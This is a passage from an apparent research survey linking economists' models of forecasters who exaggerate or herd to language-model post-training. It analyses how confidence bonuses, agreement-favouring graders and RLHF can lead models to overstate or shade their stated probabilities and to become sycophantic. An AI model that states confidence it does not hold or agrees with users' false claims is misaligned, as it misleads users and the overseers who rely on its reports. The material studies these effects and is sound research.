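Other results conflict too. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* tests for herding using mergers between brokerages, which change how many analysts follow a company. In the theory behind the test, forecasts move closer together as the number of forecasters grows only if each has an incentive to match the others. The evidence favored herding. Cohn and Juergens (2014) estimated that when an analyst's new forecast is one cent above a colleague's, the colleague raises hers by 0.21 to 0.36 cents. They found no support for career-driven herding or its opposite, and the revisions could be honest, since an honest analyst would also learn from a colleague's forecast.

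Whether forecasters exaggerate or herd may depend on circumstances. Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, found that forecasters exaggerated in most industrial economies but herded in a set of emerging markets and when uncertainty was high. This partly fits the contest model, in which forecasters exaggerate less when public information is poor. But that model never predicts herding, so herding in a crisis would have to come from some other motive.

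### Which analysts exaggerate most?

Chen and Jiang tried to tell strategy from overconfidence by comparing analysts. They measured an analyst's ability by how often her forecast fell on the same side of the consensus as the reported earnings. Exaggeration doesn't affect this measure, because it only moves her forecast farther from the consensus on the same side. They measured her track record in the same way, but used only the forecasts she had made so far.

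If analysts become overconfident by taking credit for lucky successes, those with better track records should overweight their signals more, and ability should make no difference among analysts with the same record. If analysts know how good they are and exaggerate on purpose, the weaker ones should exaggerate more, because they have less of a future in the profession to lose.

The data favored the explanation that analysts distort their forecasts strategically. Among analysts with similar records, the slope for favorable news was about 0.79 higher for an analyst at the 25th percentile of ability than for one at the 75th. Analysts also overweighted their information more for heavily traded stocks, where a striking forecast can bring their employer more commission. They gave more weight to good news when their employer had underwriting business with the company, and they distorted their forecasts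 less when the earnings announcement was close.

The result on ability is weaker evidence of shading than it looks. An analyst who doesn't realize that her signals are poor may honestly give them as much weight as abler analysts give theirs, and so overweight them more. The results on trading and underwriting are stronger evidence, since neither activity should change an honest analyst's opinion of next quarter's earnings.

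### Published forecasts and beliefs about the economy

Each quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks about 40 forecasters to predict growth, inflation, interest rates and other figures for its Survey of Professional Forecasters. They predict the same quarter several times as it approaches, so researchers can compare their revisions with their errors. In *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) found that individual forecasters typically overreact, so after one raises a forecast, the outcome tends to fall short of it. The average forecast underreacts, so after it rises, the outcome tends to be higher still. Both can happen because the noise in individual signals cancels out in the average.

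Many economists take these answers as beliefs and conclude that forecasters process news badly. Gemmi and Valchev (2026), in *Biased surveys*, argue instead that forecasters hold sound beliefs and exaggerate them to stand out. A forecaster who wants to stand out will give more weight to information her rivals lack and less to information they share, whereas one who overreacts to all news will also overreact to shared news.

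In the 2023 working-paper version, Gemmi and Valchev tested this on 15 variables. They related each forecaster's error to her own revision since the previous quarter and to public news, measured as the amount by which the previous quarter's consensus had exceeded her own forecast. The consensus counted as news because the survey publishes it only after everyone has answered. For real GDP growth three quarters ahead, each point of upward revision went with an outcome 0.34 points lower relative to her forecast, holding public news fixed, and each point of public news went with an outcome 0.57 points higher, holding the revision fixed. So forecasters gave too much weight to their own information and too little to the consensus.

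Forecasters underreacted to the consensus for all 15 variables, with coefficients from 0.44 to 0.93. Their overreaction to private information was statistically clear for 12. They also underreacted more to the old consensus than to the latest official data, as we'd expect if they were steering away from their rivals' numbers and not just ignoring public news.

Gemmi and Valchev then ran the same test on the Greenbook forecasts, which Federal Reserve staff prepare for the Fed's own policy meetings rather than for clients. The Fed publishes them only five years later. For eight of the 11 variables compared, neither coefficient differed clearly from zero. Both coefficients differed clearly from zero for two kinds of government spending, as did the coefficient on public news for consumer prices. These estimates are less precise than the survey's because the Greenbook gives only one forecast at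 a time. For real GDP, the coefficient on public news was 0.22, and its margin of error just reaches the survey's estimate of 0.57. Fed economists also differ from the survey's forecasters in more than their incentives. They pool their information and argue over a joint forecast, which might curb overconfidence as well as showmanship.

To estimate the reporting gap itself, Gemmi and Valchev fitted a model in which forecasters dislike errors but like to be far from the average forecast. A parameter λ sets the strength of the second taste, and the best report is

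report = belief + λ/(1 − λ) × (belief − expected average forecast)

If Nora believes 3% and expects the others to average 2.5%, she reports 3.5% when λ is 0.5. The estimates of λ averaged about 0.7, and at that value she would report almost 4.2%. Using these estimates, Gemmi and Valchev could infer forecasters' beliefs from their published forecasts.

| | Dispersion of published forecasts | Estimated dispersion of beliefs | Mean squared error of the published average | Estimated mean squared error of the average belief |
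|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 1.14 |
| Consumer prices | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Business investment | 7.38 | 6.01 | 4.12 | 5.30 |
| State and local government spending | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

By these estimates, forecasters' beliefs differ much less than their forecasts do, and exaggeration makes the published average more accurate. For example, when growth is really 4%, honest forecasters in Nora's position average only 3%, while those who use the contest weight average 3.24%. The extra noise in their individual forecasts cancels out in the average.

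These figures measure a reporting gap only if forecasters' beliefs are rational, as the model assumes. Vera's overconfidence would appear in the table as strategy. The model also produces much less neglect of public news than the survey shows, with a coefficient for real GDP of 0.13 in the model and 0.57 in the survey. Gemmi and Valchev take this as a sign that their estimates are conservative, but it could equally mean that forecasters neglect the consensus for some additional reason. The last row of the table also implies, implausibly, that forecasters of state and local spending agree almost perfectly in private and invent nearly all the differences in their reports.

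### An anonymous survey

The Philadelphia survey publishes individual forecasts without names, so forecasters have no obvious reason to exaggerate in it. Gemmi and Valchev argue that forecasters submit numbers they have already prepared for clients. They report that when the European Central Bank surveyed its own, similar panel in 2013, 82% of members said they submitted their latest available forecast and only 18% said they prepared a new one. In 2008, fewer than 10% prepared a new one. Marinovic and colleagues had suggested that forecasters might also worry that the survey's editor would notice a difference between their public and anonymous numbers.

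Gemmi and Valchev add that individual forecasters overreact in much the same way in the Blue Chip survey, which does print names. We would see this if forecasters copied their public numbers into the anonymous survey, but also if they reported their true beliefs in both. Their reply makes exaggeration in an anonymous survey plausible, but it also means that we can't use this kind of anonymity to test whether forecasters are exaggerating.

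### The case for overconfidence

In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, Broer and Kohlhas (2024) also found that individuals revise too much, using the Philadelphia survey's inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2020, but they think the cause is the forecasters' beliefs. The forecasters overreacted to some public information, including the previous consensus, and underreacted to other public information, such as changes in the exchange rate. A wish to stand out from the consensus doesn't explain why they overreacted to it.

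The two papers reach different conclusions about the consensus partly because they use different tests. Broer and Kohlhas relate errors to the level of the old consensus. Gemmi and Valchev relate them to the difference between the old consensus and the forecaster's own earlier forecast, and they argue that leaving out the earlier forecast distorts the result. When they included it, they found underreaction for every variable. Broer and Kohlhas measure whether a forecaster's forecast moves with a public number more than a rational forecast would, and they don't claim to measure the weight she gives to one source among all her others. Both results could therefore be true of the same people.

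In Broer and Kohlhas's explanation, forecasters think their information is better than it is and better than their rivals'. Such a forecaster overreacts to her own signals. She also discounts the consensus because she thinks it rests on poor information. But she expects poorly informed people to hardly move their forecasts, so when the consensus rises by half a point, she infers that something big has happened. She underreacts to the consensus if the first mistake is larger and overreacts if the second is.

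Respondents to the survey give probabilities for different ranges of inflation as well as point forecasts. Broer and Kohlhas use these probabilities, with separate data on what people think others expect, to support their assumption of overconfidence. But the probabilities are reports too, and a forecaster who wants to look well informed has a reason to make her range narrow. Broer and Kohlhas also found almost identical overreaction among forecasters at financial firms (a coefficient of −0.377) and at other large companies (−0.379). If competition for clients caused the overreaction, we might expect a difference, though forecasters outside finance can also care about their reputations.

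Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, found a better way to measure what forecasters knew. The survey form prints the latest official figures next to the blanks for forecasters' answers, so respondents very likely see them. Each forecaster had predicted those figures a quarter earlier, and the difference between the figures and her predictions is the public news she received. Adam and colleagues used this difference to split each forecast revision into a response to public news, a response to the forecaster's earlier beliefs and a remainder, which they attribute mostly to private information.

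Forecasters gave too much weight to their earlier beliefs for every variable. They overreacted to the remainder for nearly all variables and underreacted to public news for most. A model of honest but overconfident forecasters reproduces all three patterns if those forecasters underestimate the standard deviation of the noise in their private information by a factor of two to five. After a 4% signal, Vera would believe 3.6% if the factor were two and 3.92% if it were five.

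Adam and colleagues don't claim to know why forecasters rely too much on private information. They list overconfidence and Gemmi and Valchev's strategic motive as possible reasons. Their decomposition shows more directly than earlier work which information forecasters overweight, but it doesn't separate these explanations, because a forecaster trying to win a contest would also overweight private information.

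Both causes could operate together. *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking* (Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao, 2026) compared forecasts that the same analysts made on the same day about the same companies. The analysts underreacted to news about earnings and overreacted to news about capital spending. Neither general overconfidence nor a general wish to stay close to the consensus can explain both patterns.

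In Banerjee and colleagues' model, analysts shade toward the consensus but also enjoy believing that their information is good. Self-deception costs more for earnings, which investors check soon and closely, than for capital spending, which is slower to appear and matters less to an analyst's evaluation. So analysts stay realistic about earnings, where shading dominates, and flatter themselves about capital spending. They also overreacted more at longer horizons and when they had followed a company for longer. (Banerjee and colleagues cite Gemmi and Valchev as support for the herding motive, although Gemmi and Valchev found an incentive to stand out.)

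The comparison rules out some simple explanations but doesn't establish wishful thinking. Close scrutiny of earnings forecasts may keep an analyst's beliefs realistic, or it may only stop her from publishing exaggerated numbers she never believed.

### Forecasts without the usual incentives

Analysts' earnings forecasts often begin the year too high and come down as the announcement approaches. Many researchers take this "walk-down" as a sign of strategy, since analysts please a company's managers with optimism early on and later with a target the company can beat. Patatoukas, Yezegel and Zeng (2018), in *Forecast Walk-Downs and Strategic Incentives for Bias*, found that GDP growth forecasts also walked down among forecasters affiliated with the Federal Reserve System, who have no managers to please and strong reasons to be unbiased.

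Patatoukas and colleagues attribute this to downturns being harder to forecast than upturns. Suppose that growth is 3% in nine years out of ten and −2% in the tenth, and nobody can predict which year will be bad. A forecaster who starts every year with the likeliest figure, 3%, and corrects it when a bad year arrives will lower her forecasts by half a point on average, even if she has no motive to mislead anyone. Stock analysts may still have such a motive, but the walk-down alone doesn't prove it.

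Cases where forecasters become anonymous give better evidence, because hiding a forecaster's name shouldn't change what she believes about a company. In *Anonymous Forecasts*, Lin studied analysts whose research became anonymous on Thomson Reuters. Compared with analysts who kept their names, they became less optimistic and more accurate. The effect was larger for analysts whom readers couldn't easily identify by other means, and where the brokerage had no existing investment-banking relationship with the company. Perhaps an existing relationship keeps up the pressure from inside the brokerage, where everyone knows who wrote the forecast.

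Anonymity seems to have mattered for these analysts, although it may do little in the Philadelphia survey. The likely reason for the difference is that the analysts' anonymous forecasts were their actual product, not copies of forecasts they had already published under their names. Lin concludes that the analysts felt less pressure to curry favor with clients. If so, their earlier optimism came at least partly from reporting more favorable forecasts than they believed.

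*Biased Forecasts and Voting* (Bizzotto, Cipullo and Reslow, 2024) compared growth forecasts made before the 2016 Brexit referendum by financial institutions, which stood to lose from Brexit, with those of forecasters who had less at stake. Financial institutions overestimated the short-term damage from a Leave vote by 0.73 percentage points more than the others did. The two groups' forecasts for a Remain vote didn't differ detectably.

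Bizzotto and colleagues' model predicts this asymmetry. People could check a forecast about leaving only if Leave won, which seemed unlikely. Exaggerating the harm from leaving therefore put less of a forecaster's reputation at risk than exaggerating the benefits of staying. The model also predicts that forecasters with more influence over voters will distort their forecasts more. Among financial institutions, those that newspapers had often mentioned overstated the damage by 0.4 points more than the others.

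Bankers might honestly have been gloomier about Brexit because they knew their own industry's exposure to it, but that wouldn't obviously explain why the most quoted banks were the gloomiest. Bizzotto and colleagues found no similar gap between financial institutions and other forecasters at the start of the 2008 financial crisis or after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so banks don't seem to turn gloomier than everyone else whenever the outlook is uncertain.

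The timing is less helpful for telling whether forecasters shaded their reports. Bizzotto and colleagues had no individual forecasts for a Leave vote from before the referendum, so they used those published a few days afterwards, when forecasts could no longer influence the vote. The average forecast was the same just before and just after the vote. The gap then shrank and had almost disappeared by the end of 2016. A strategic forecaster might keep her number for a while to avoid revealing that she had shaded it, but an honest pessimist would also change her mind gradually as better figures came in.

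### Telling a false report from a mistaken belief

A longer record wouldn't distinguish Nora from Vera, because they publish the same number after every signal. Researchers need to change the audience or the payoff while keeping the evidence the same, or find a second measure of what the forecaster believes.

It can be hard to change a forecaster's incentives without also changing her evidence. In *Determinants of Professional Forecasting*, Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar (2025) designed an experiment that tells randomly chosen German financial-market experts what share of their peers had made a lower growth forecast than they had. An expert who then moves toward her peers may be shading, but she may also have learned something about growth from them. Hiding a forecaster's name or changing her pay avoids this problem, and researchers can try the equivalent on a language model by asking it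 the same question under different incentives.

The forecaster must have no reason to distort a second measure of belief in the same way. Probabilities given in a survey may not meet this condition, for the reason given above, but a private bet like the one offered to Ines and Paul might. If a client privately paid Nora and Vera by a fixed rule for accuracy alone, Nora would change her forecast from 3.24% to 3%, while Vera would keep hers the same.

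## Do the forecaster models apply to a language model under training?

A language model that states probabilities during post-training is in a position like Nora's, and we can match the parts.

| Forecaster models | Language model under training |
|---|---|
| Nora | The model |
| Her clients, or the contest organizer | The grader |
| Reputation, or a prize | The reward |
| What everyone already expects | The probability the grader already expects |
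| Her private signal | Information in the model's activations that the grader lacks |
| The growth figure published later | The correct answer, if the grader has it |

Nora shades her forecast on purpose, but a language model can learn to do the same without any wish to deceive. Suppose its internal belief in an answer is 70%, and the number it states varies a little from one attempt to the next. If the attempts with higher numbers earn more reward, training makes higher numbers more common. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) say in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that their model of an AI agent reporting its confidence describes the incentives that training creates, not a decision by the agent to misreport.

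They also ran an experiment in which selection alone was enough to concentrate confidence just above a threshold. A small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, answered 100 questions up to 32 times each. For each question, the researchers kept the answer with the highest score, which was a Brier score plus a bonus if the confidence passed the threshold. (They measured confidence by the average probability of the answer's tokens, not by asking for a number.) With the threshold at 70%, they looked at questions the model got right less than 70% of the time. On these questions, 65.8% of the kept answers had a confidence within ten points above the threshold, compared with 19.2% of answers picked at random. The model never changed, so a change in its beliefs can't explain the difference.

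### Two illustrative rewards

Two simple example rewards show how far a stated probability might move. The examples use convenient numbers, not estimates of how any real grader behaves.

The first reward is a Brier score plus a bonus of λ*r* for sounding confident. For a model that believes *q* and states *r*, the expected reward is

−(r − q)² − q(1 − q) + λr

The slope of this expression is −2(*r* − *q*) + λ, which is zero when

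r = q + λ/2

With *q* = 0.7 and λ = 0.2, the best report is 80%. Reporting ten points above *q* lowers accuracy by 0.01 and raises the bonus by 0.02.

Training would get there by gradually raising the model's reports. If the reports vary evenly around the model's belief of 70%, then 65% and 75% lose the same amount of accuracy on average, but 75% gets a larger bonus and becomes more common. The reports keep rising until they center on 80%, where 75% and 85% get the same total score. Lovén and colleagues prove more generally that when reports vary symmetrically around the belief, training under a Brier score with any bonus that rises with confidence never settles on honest reporting.

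The size of the gap depends on the scoring rule. Under a logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the best report with the same bonus would be about 74%. With no scoring rule, nothing offsets the bonus, so the best report is 100%. Lovén and colleagues say that ordinary training from human feedback has no such rule, because its reward models learn from people's preferences between answers and not from how well stated probabilities matched outcomes.

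A bonus can also depend on a threshold, as when an agent may act without asking a human only if it states at least 80%. An agent that believes 70% loses 0.01 in expected score by stating 80%, so 80% is its best report if the bonus is larger than that. With a bonus of 0.04, the agent reports 80% for any belief between 60% and 80%, and a reader can't tell which of those beliefs it holds. With the smooth bonus, a reader who knew λ could recover the belief by subtracting ten points.

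An overseer who expects inflation can raise the threshold. If the bonus is 0.01, requiring a report of 90% admits only agents whose belief is at least 80%, although those with beliefs between 80% and 90% all misstate them. However, training might not produce this inflation. If the agent's reports all stay close to 70%, none of them earns the bonus, so training has no inflated reports to reinforce.

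The second reward is a Brier score minus a penalty for straying from the probability *m* that the grader expects:

−(r − q)² − q(1 − q) − k(r − m)²

This is highest when

r = (q + km) / (1 + k)

With *q* = 0.7, *m* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.25, the best report is 66%, so the model shades toward the grader's expectation. If the grader expected 90% instead, the best report would be 74%, so shading can make a model sound surer than it is. The confidence bonus produces a report of 80%, which is exaggeration if the grader expected 50% and shading if the grader expected 90%.

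Both calculations assume that the model's belief is accurate. Nora maximizes the reward she expects, but training responds to the rewards the grader actually gives. Suppose a model believes 50% about a class of answers that are right 70% of the time. A plain Brier reward will train it to state 70%. If its belief stays at 50%, it ends up like Clara, with a good record and a 20-point reporting gap. So in training, a proper scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities whether or not they match the model's beliefs. The issue doesn't arise for Lovén and colleagues, who assume that the agent knows the true probability exactly.

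### An expert and a quack before the same judge

Many training rewards come from a person's choice between two answers. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, model such a choice. An expert, who knows the answer to a question, and a quack, who knows nothing about it, each give an answer, and each wants only to be chosen. The judge wants to choose the expert but doesn't know which speaker that is. Her own rough knowledge lets her reject answers that can't be right.

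Their main application is comparing chatbots. The expert is a system with access to the source or tool the question requires, the quack is a system without it, and the judge is a human evaluator. The systems give answers rather than probabilities, so the model is closer to Nora's growth forecast than to Paul's 90%.

Suppose the answer is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the judge's own estimate is off by up to 20 points in either direction. She rejects any answer more than 20 points from her estimate. A quack that says 50 has a 40% chance of avoiding rejection, while one that says 100 has a 20% chance. If the judge tosses a coin whenever she rejects neither answer, the quack wins 20% of the time by saying 50 and 10% of the time by saying 100. It therefore panders by giving a moderate answer that she is likely to find plausible.

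In the judge's best equilibrium, she instead tends to favor the more extreme answer when both survive. A quack that says 50 and survives then wins 43% of the time, and one that says 100 and survives wins 87%. Either way, its overall chance of winning is about 17%. Since every answer gives it the same chance, it has no reason to pander, and in equilibrium it picks its answers at random from the same distribution as the true ones.

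The judge loses no accuracy by breaking ties this way, because she never has to choose an answer that she finds less credible. Suppose the two answers are 75 and 90, and her own estimate is 80. It is just as likely that the truth is 75 and the quack guessed 90 as the reverse, so she can favor 90.

Unlike the quack, the expert does best by telling the truth instead of going for the extreme answers. The true answer always survives the judge's check, so the expert has more to lose by moving away from it. If the truth is 50 and the expert says 75, its chance of surviving falls from 100% to 37.5%. For a quack, the same move lowers the chance only from 40% to 37%. The tie-breaking rule gives the quack just enough to make up for its loss, which is too little to make up for the expert's.

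With these numbers, the judge picks the expert about 83% of the time, and 91% if her own estimate is never off by more than 10 points. Hörner and Onuchic show that she can't do better by committing to another rule in advance or by having the speakers debate. But the game also has worse equilibria, including one where both speakers say things unrelated to the truth and she picks at random.

The quack panders in several variants of the model, even in the best equilibrium:

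- If true answers cluster tightly enough around the middle, it stops giving extreme answers. The judge would choose an extreme answer whenever it was plausible, but that happens too rarely to be worth the risk.
- If the judge already trusts one speaker more, that speaker panders when it is the quack. With 60–40 odds in its favor, it keeps to answers between about 17 and 83, while the less trusted speaker, as the quack, still uses the whole range.
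- If the judge's errors follow a smooth bell-like curve, no answer is strictly impossible. The quack then uses the whole range but gives moderate answers more often than they are true.

### Why the expert stays honest when Nora doesn't

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of reputation, full honesty is impossible. Hörner and Onuchic attribute the difference from their own model mainly to the judge's choice of speaker. Nora's payoff is her clients' opinion of her, so two forecasters who look equally good must get equal payoffs. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, the judge's opinion matters only through the speaker she picks, so she can treat equally credible speakers differently. If she tosses a coin to choose between them, the pressure to pander returns. Hörner and Onuchic say the same would happen in chatbot training if the reward were simply the evaluator's estimate of how likely each system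 was to be the informed one.

The expert's signal can be noisy, as long as the quack has only a degraded copy of it. The proof doesn't cover two speakers with independent noisy signals. "Truthful" here means revealing the signal, so after a 4% signal Nora would say 4% even though she believes 3%, and her listeners would work out her belief from what she said.

For language models, the main doubt is whether real graders break ties in this way. Hörner and Onuchic cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which human raters favored answers that matched the user's beliefs, which would push answers toward what the grader already thinks. The two answers in a training comparison also often come from the same model, so there may be no expert and quack to tell apart.

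The model also leaves out honest mistakes, such as a chatbot sincerely repeating a false fact it has learned. The quack in the model knows that it doesn't know the answer, so every false answer is a bluff.

### Training can change the belief

The economists' models assume that the forecaster's belief is fixed and predict what she will report. Training a language model adjusts the network that produces both its activations and its answer, so it can change the belief as well as the report. If a confidence bonus raises a model's stated probability from 70% to 80%, the belief may have stayed at 70%, which leaves a reporting gap, or risen to 80%, which is a belief error. A grader that scores only the stated probability gives the same reward in both cases.

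In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that post-training leaves part of a model's internal workings largely unchanged. They compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B from before and after post-training. In each version they found the "truthfulness direction", the average difference between the activations for true and false statements. The directions were very similar, and the one from the original model also steered the post-trained model's judgments of truth.

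They also copied activations from one version into the other to see where each stored its facts. Post-training barely changed the locations. Activations from the original model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed, which suggests that post-training added new ways of representing knowledge.

These tests used simple statements, such as which country a city is in. They show that true and false statements remain separated along much the same direction, but a model's confidence in a particular claim could still move along that direction. The training examined in these tests also did not deliberately reward overstated confidence.

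Ye and colleagues show that training can change more than the wording of a report. Given the same news articles, their forecasting model had a Brier score about 0.06 better after training than before. Without any articles, the score was still 0.035 better, so part of the improvement may come from correcting a general habit, such as stating numbers that are too high. The researchers attribute the rest to the trained model getting more out of the articles, which would mean its beliefs are sounder. Two models from other families also forecast more accurately with articles found by the trained version than with articles found by the untrained one.

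### Graders that don't adjust

Nora's shading fails because her clients adjust for it, but a reward model usually stays fixed during a round of training. If its scores reflect a consistent misreading of reports, the language model keeps earning reward from that error, and nothing pushes its reports toward the coarse "above" or "below" of Nora's equilibrium.

Whether Nora shades her forecast depends on how clients misread it. She shades it if they take it for her honest belief. But Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that if clients mistake it for her raw signal, their error makes her honest belief, 3%, her best forecast.

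With a fixed grader, reporting gaps can also all go in one direction. A rational audience would prevent this by correcting for the exaggeration, but a grader that always rewards confidence more highly makes no such correction, so a model trained on its rewards could overstate its confidence on almost every question. Developers sometimes replace their graders, so some correction may come between rounds of training.

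### Rewards without the truth

Nora's clients learn the growth figure before they judge her. An automatic check on a math problem also uses the correct answer, but a person comparing two answers about an obscure subject may not know which is right. The reward then depends on which answer looks right to that person.

Economists have also studied reports that can't be checked against a known answer, with conflicting results. In Prendergast's 1993 model of "yes men", a boss compares a worker's report with her own impression, and the worker shifts his report toward what he thinks her impression is. In a 1996 model by Prendergast and Stole, the market never observes the truth, and managers who know their own ability exaggerate to look talented. We therefore can't predict which way reports will move without knowing whether the grader treats agreement or boldness as the sign of a good answer.

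If the grader doesn't know the truth, it can't compute the Brier score in the illustrative rewards. With only the penalty for straying from the grader's expectation, the model's best report is that expectation, 50%, and with only the bonus, it is 100%. These are the best reports whatever the model believes, so the stated number carries no information about its belief.

### Habits that aren't equilibrium strategies

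Training may stop before it reaches an equilibrium, or may never settle.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a simple learning program in Crawford and Sobel's game of partisan advice. The program observes a number and sends a message about it. It gradually favors messages that have earned more in the past, while a listener who knows its current habits responds as well as possible.

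When the program and the listener have the same goal, any habits that last must convey most of the useful information. In the paper's main example, those habits achieve at least 98% of the possible benefit. But the program can still learn to exaggerate. Because it sometimes tries messages at random, the listener discounts all its messages, and the program gets more reward by overstating to offset the discount. This reporting gap comes from how the program learns, since there is no conflict of interest.

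When the program is rewarded for getting the listener to choose a higher number than the listener would like, the theory predicts no stable outcome. In simulations, the program used a single message for all the highest numbers. For lower numbers, it kept inflating its messages and the listener kept adjusting, so the language never stopped changing. The messages still revealed nearly everything about the lower numbers, and both sides did better than in the best equilibrium.

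Equilibrium theory alone would predict less communication. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies Crawford and Sobel's result to learning agents and treats it as a limit that no architecture can exceed. For numbers from 0 to 1, a sender who wants the listener to choose 0.05 too high can convey at most three distinct messages. That limit applies to agents that have reached an equilibrium, and Calvano and colleagues' program never reaches one and keeps cycling. But their listener adjusts faster than the program, whereas a reward model usually doesn't adjust at all, so we shouldn't expect a language model to go through the same cycles.

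Their result does raise a doubt about the honest equilibrium with the expert and the quack. In that equilibrium, the quack must spread its answers in exactly the right proportions, although every answer earns the same reward. Equal rewards give it no incentive during training to keep those proportions. If its answers drifted toward the middle, the judge would have reason to change how she chooses.

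Unlike Paul's strategy, a learned habit can also outlast its reward. A model that has learned to state 80% when it believes 70% may keep doing so after training ends and the rewards stop. It might even use 80% when deciding whether to take a bet, and would then look like Ines.

### Which predictions survive

The forecaster models' predictions that apply best to language models follow directly from the grader's rule. If the grader rewards higher numbers, training should raise stated probabilities, and raise them further when the bonus is larger or the accuracy score is weaker. If the grader rewards agreement, stated probabilities should move toward what the grader expects. Neither prediction requires the model to intend anything or the grader to know the truth, but the model has to produce the higher-reward reports during training before training can reinforce them.

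For a language model, the claim that a fixed accuracy rule restores honesty holds only in a weaker form. Such a rule should bring the model's stated probabilities closer to how often its answers are right, but not necessarily closer to its beliefs.

The predictions that depend on a rational audience are less likely to hold. We have no strong reason to expect coarse reports, or reporting gaps that average out to zero, from a language model trained against a fixed grader. The prediction of an honest expert also depends on a judge who favors the less expected answer when she can't decide. None of the forecaster models predicts whether a language model's belief will move with its stated probability. If a confidence bonus raises that probability from 70% to 80%, the language model could become like either Paul or Ines.

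## How do different training rewards change the probabilities a model states?

Developers reward language models for answers that people like, for answers that an automatic check marks as right and, less often, for stating accurate probabilities. Studies of these rewards nearly always compare a model's confidence with outcomes, so they can't show whether training changed only the probabilities the model states or its beliefs as well.

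The studies also use "confidence" to mean different things. Some use the number a model states when asked, while others use the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. In one experiment described below, the same training made the model less overconfident by the first measure and more overconfident by the second.

### Training on human approval

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. Before post-training, the probability the model gave each answer letter closely matched how often that letter was right, but the match was much worse afterwards. The model's average score on a separate set of multiple-choice exams hardly changed, so it hadn't obviously lost knowledge.

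The GPT-4 result is based on token probabilities for the letters A to D, not on numbers the model stated. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was better calibrated than their token probabilities. The GPT-4 result is therefore weak evidence about what the model would have said if asked.

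A smaller comparison helps to show which step of post-training worsens calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. The original and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also been trained on preferences between answers. The paper's explanation is that the first two learned only by predicting text, which uses a proper scoring rule (the logarithmic score) on each token, while preference training doesn't use a proper scoring rule.

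Preference training can also reward confidence directly. Leng and colleagues found in 2024 that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, which acts like the confidence bonus in the earlier example. But some of the overconfidence may have a different source. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to evidence that models trained for conversation are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it.

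### How a preference for agreement grows

Raters may reward agreement as well as confidence. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that raters preferred answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can turn a mild preference of this kind into a strong tendency for the model to agree with users.

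Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer, and the model would agree 30% of the time before training. Raters who compare an agreeing answer with a correction choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. The usual reward model converts such choices into scores using log odds, so agreement scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the idealized version of training that Shapira and colleagues analyze, each answer's probability changes according to

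new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

where *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the training. With β = 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 1.5 and the model agrees 39% of the time. With β = 4, they rise by a factor of about 5 and it agrees 68% of the time. A model that agreed only 1% of the time at first would reach just 5%, so the effect is largest where the model was undecided.

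This example gives every agreeing answer the same reward. When rewards vary, strong training can lead the model to give mostly a few agreeing answers with very high rewards, even if agreeing answers get lower rewards on average than other answers.

To test the mechanism, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they used public reward models to score 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more answers, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favored it and less common on the others.

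The model itself never changed, as in Lovén and colleagues' experiment, so a change in belief can't explain the extra agreement. A change in belief could contribute when developers train a model on the same reward. This experiment concerns whole answers, but a reward for agreement should also move stated probabilities toward whatever the user seems to think.

Raters might favor agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 30%, but the developer would need a reliable way to detect such answers.

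### Forecasts that seem too cautious

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, found what looks like the opposite problem, underconfidence. They built a system from versions of GPT-4 that searched the news and forecast real events. Its Brier score was 0.179, worse than the 0.149 for the combined forecasts of human crowds. The system was well calibrated overall, but it rarely gave low probabilities, and most of its remaining calibration error came from underconfidence. On questions where the crowd was within five points of certainty, the researchers report that its accuracy was 7% higher but its Brier score was 0.04 worse. We would expect this pattern from a forecaster who picks the right side but states probabilities too close to 50%.

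Halawi and colleagues suggested that safety training had taught the model to hedge, meaning to answer cautiously. OpenAI's report gives this some support by listing excessive hedging as a possible side effect of post-training, though it refers to replies to harmless requests, not forecasts. But Halawi and colleagues didn't compare models with and without safety training, and the design of their system could also have made its forecasts cautious.

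The system combined six forecasts by dropping extreme ones and averaging the rest, which tends to keep the result away from zero and one. Three of the six came from a model fine-tuned on forecasts that beat the crowd's. Because training only on successful forecasts could make the model overconfident, the researchers discarded those more than 15 points from the crowd's forecast and averaged each of the others with it. If the crowd's forecast was 10% and the selected forecast was 2%, they trained the model to output 6%. This training moves a model's stated probabilities toward the crowd's, regardless of how safety training affected them.

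### Rewards for a right answer

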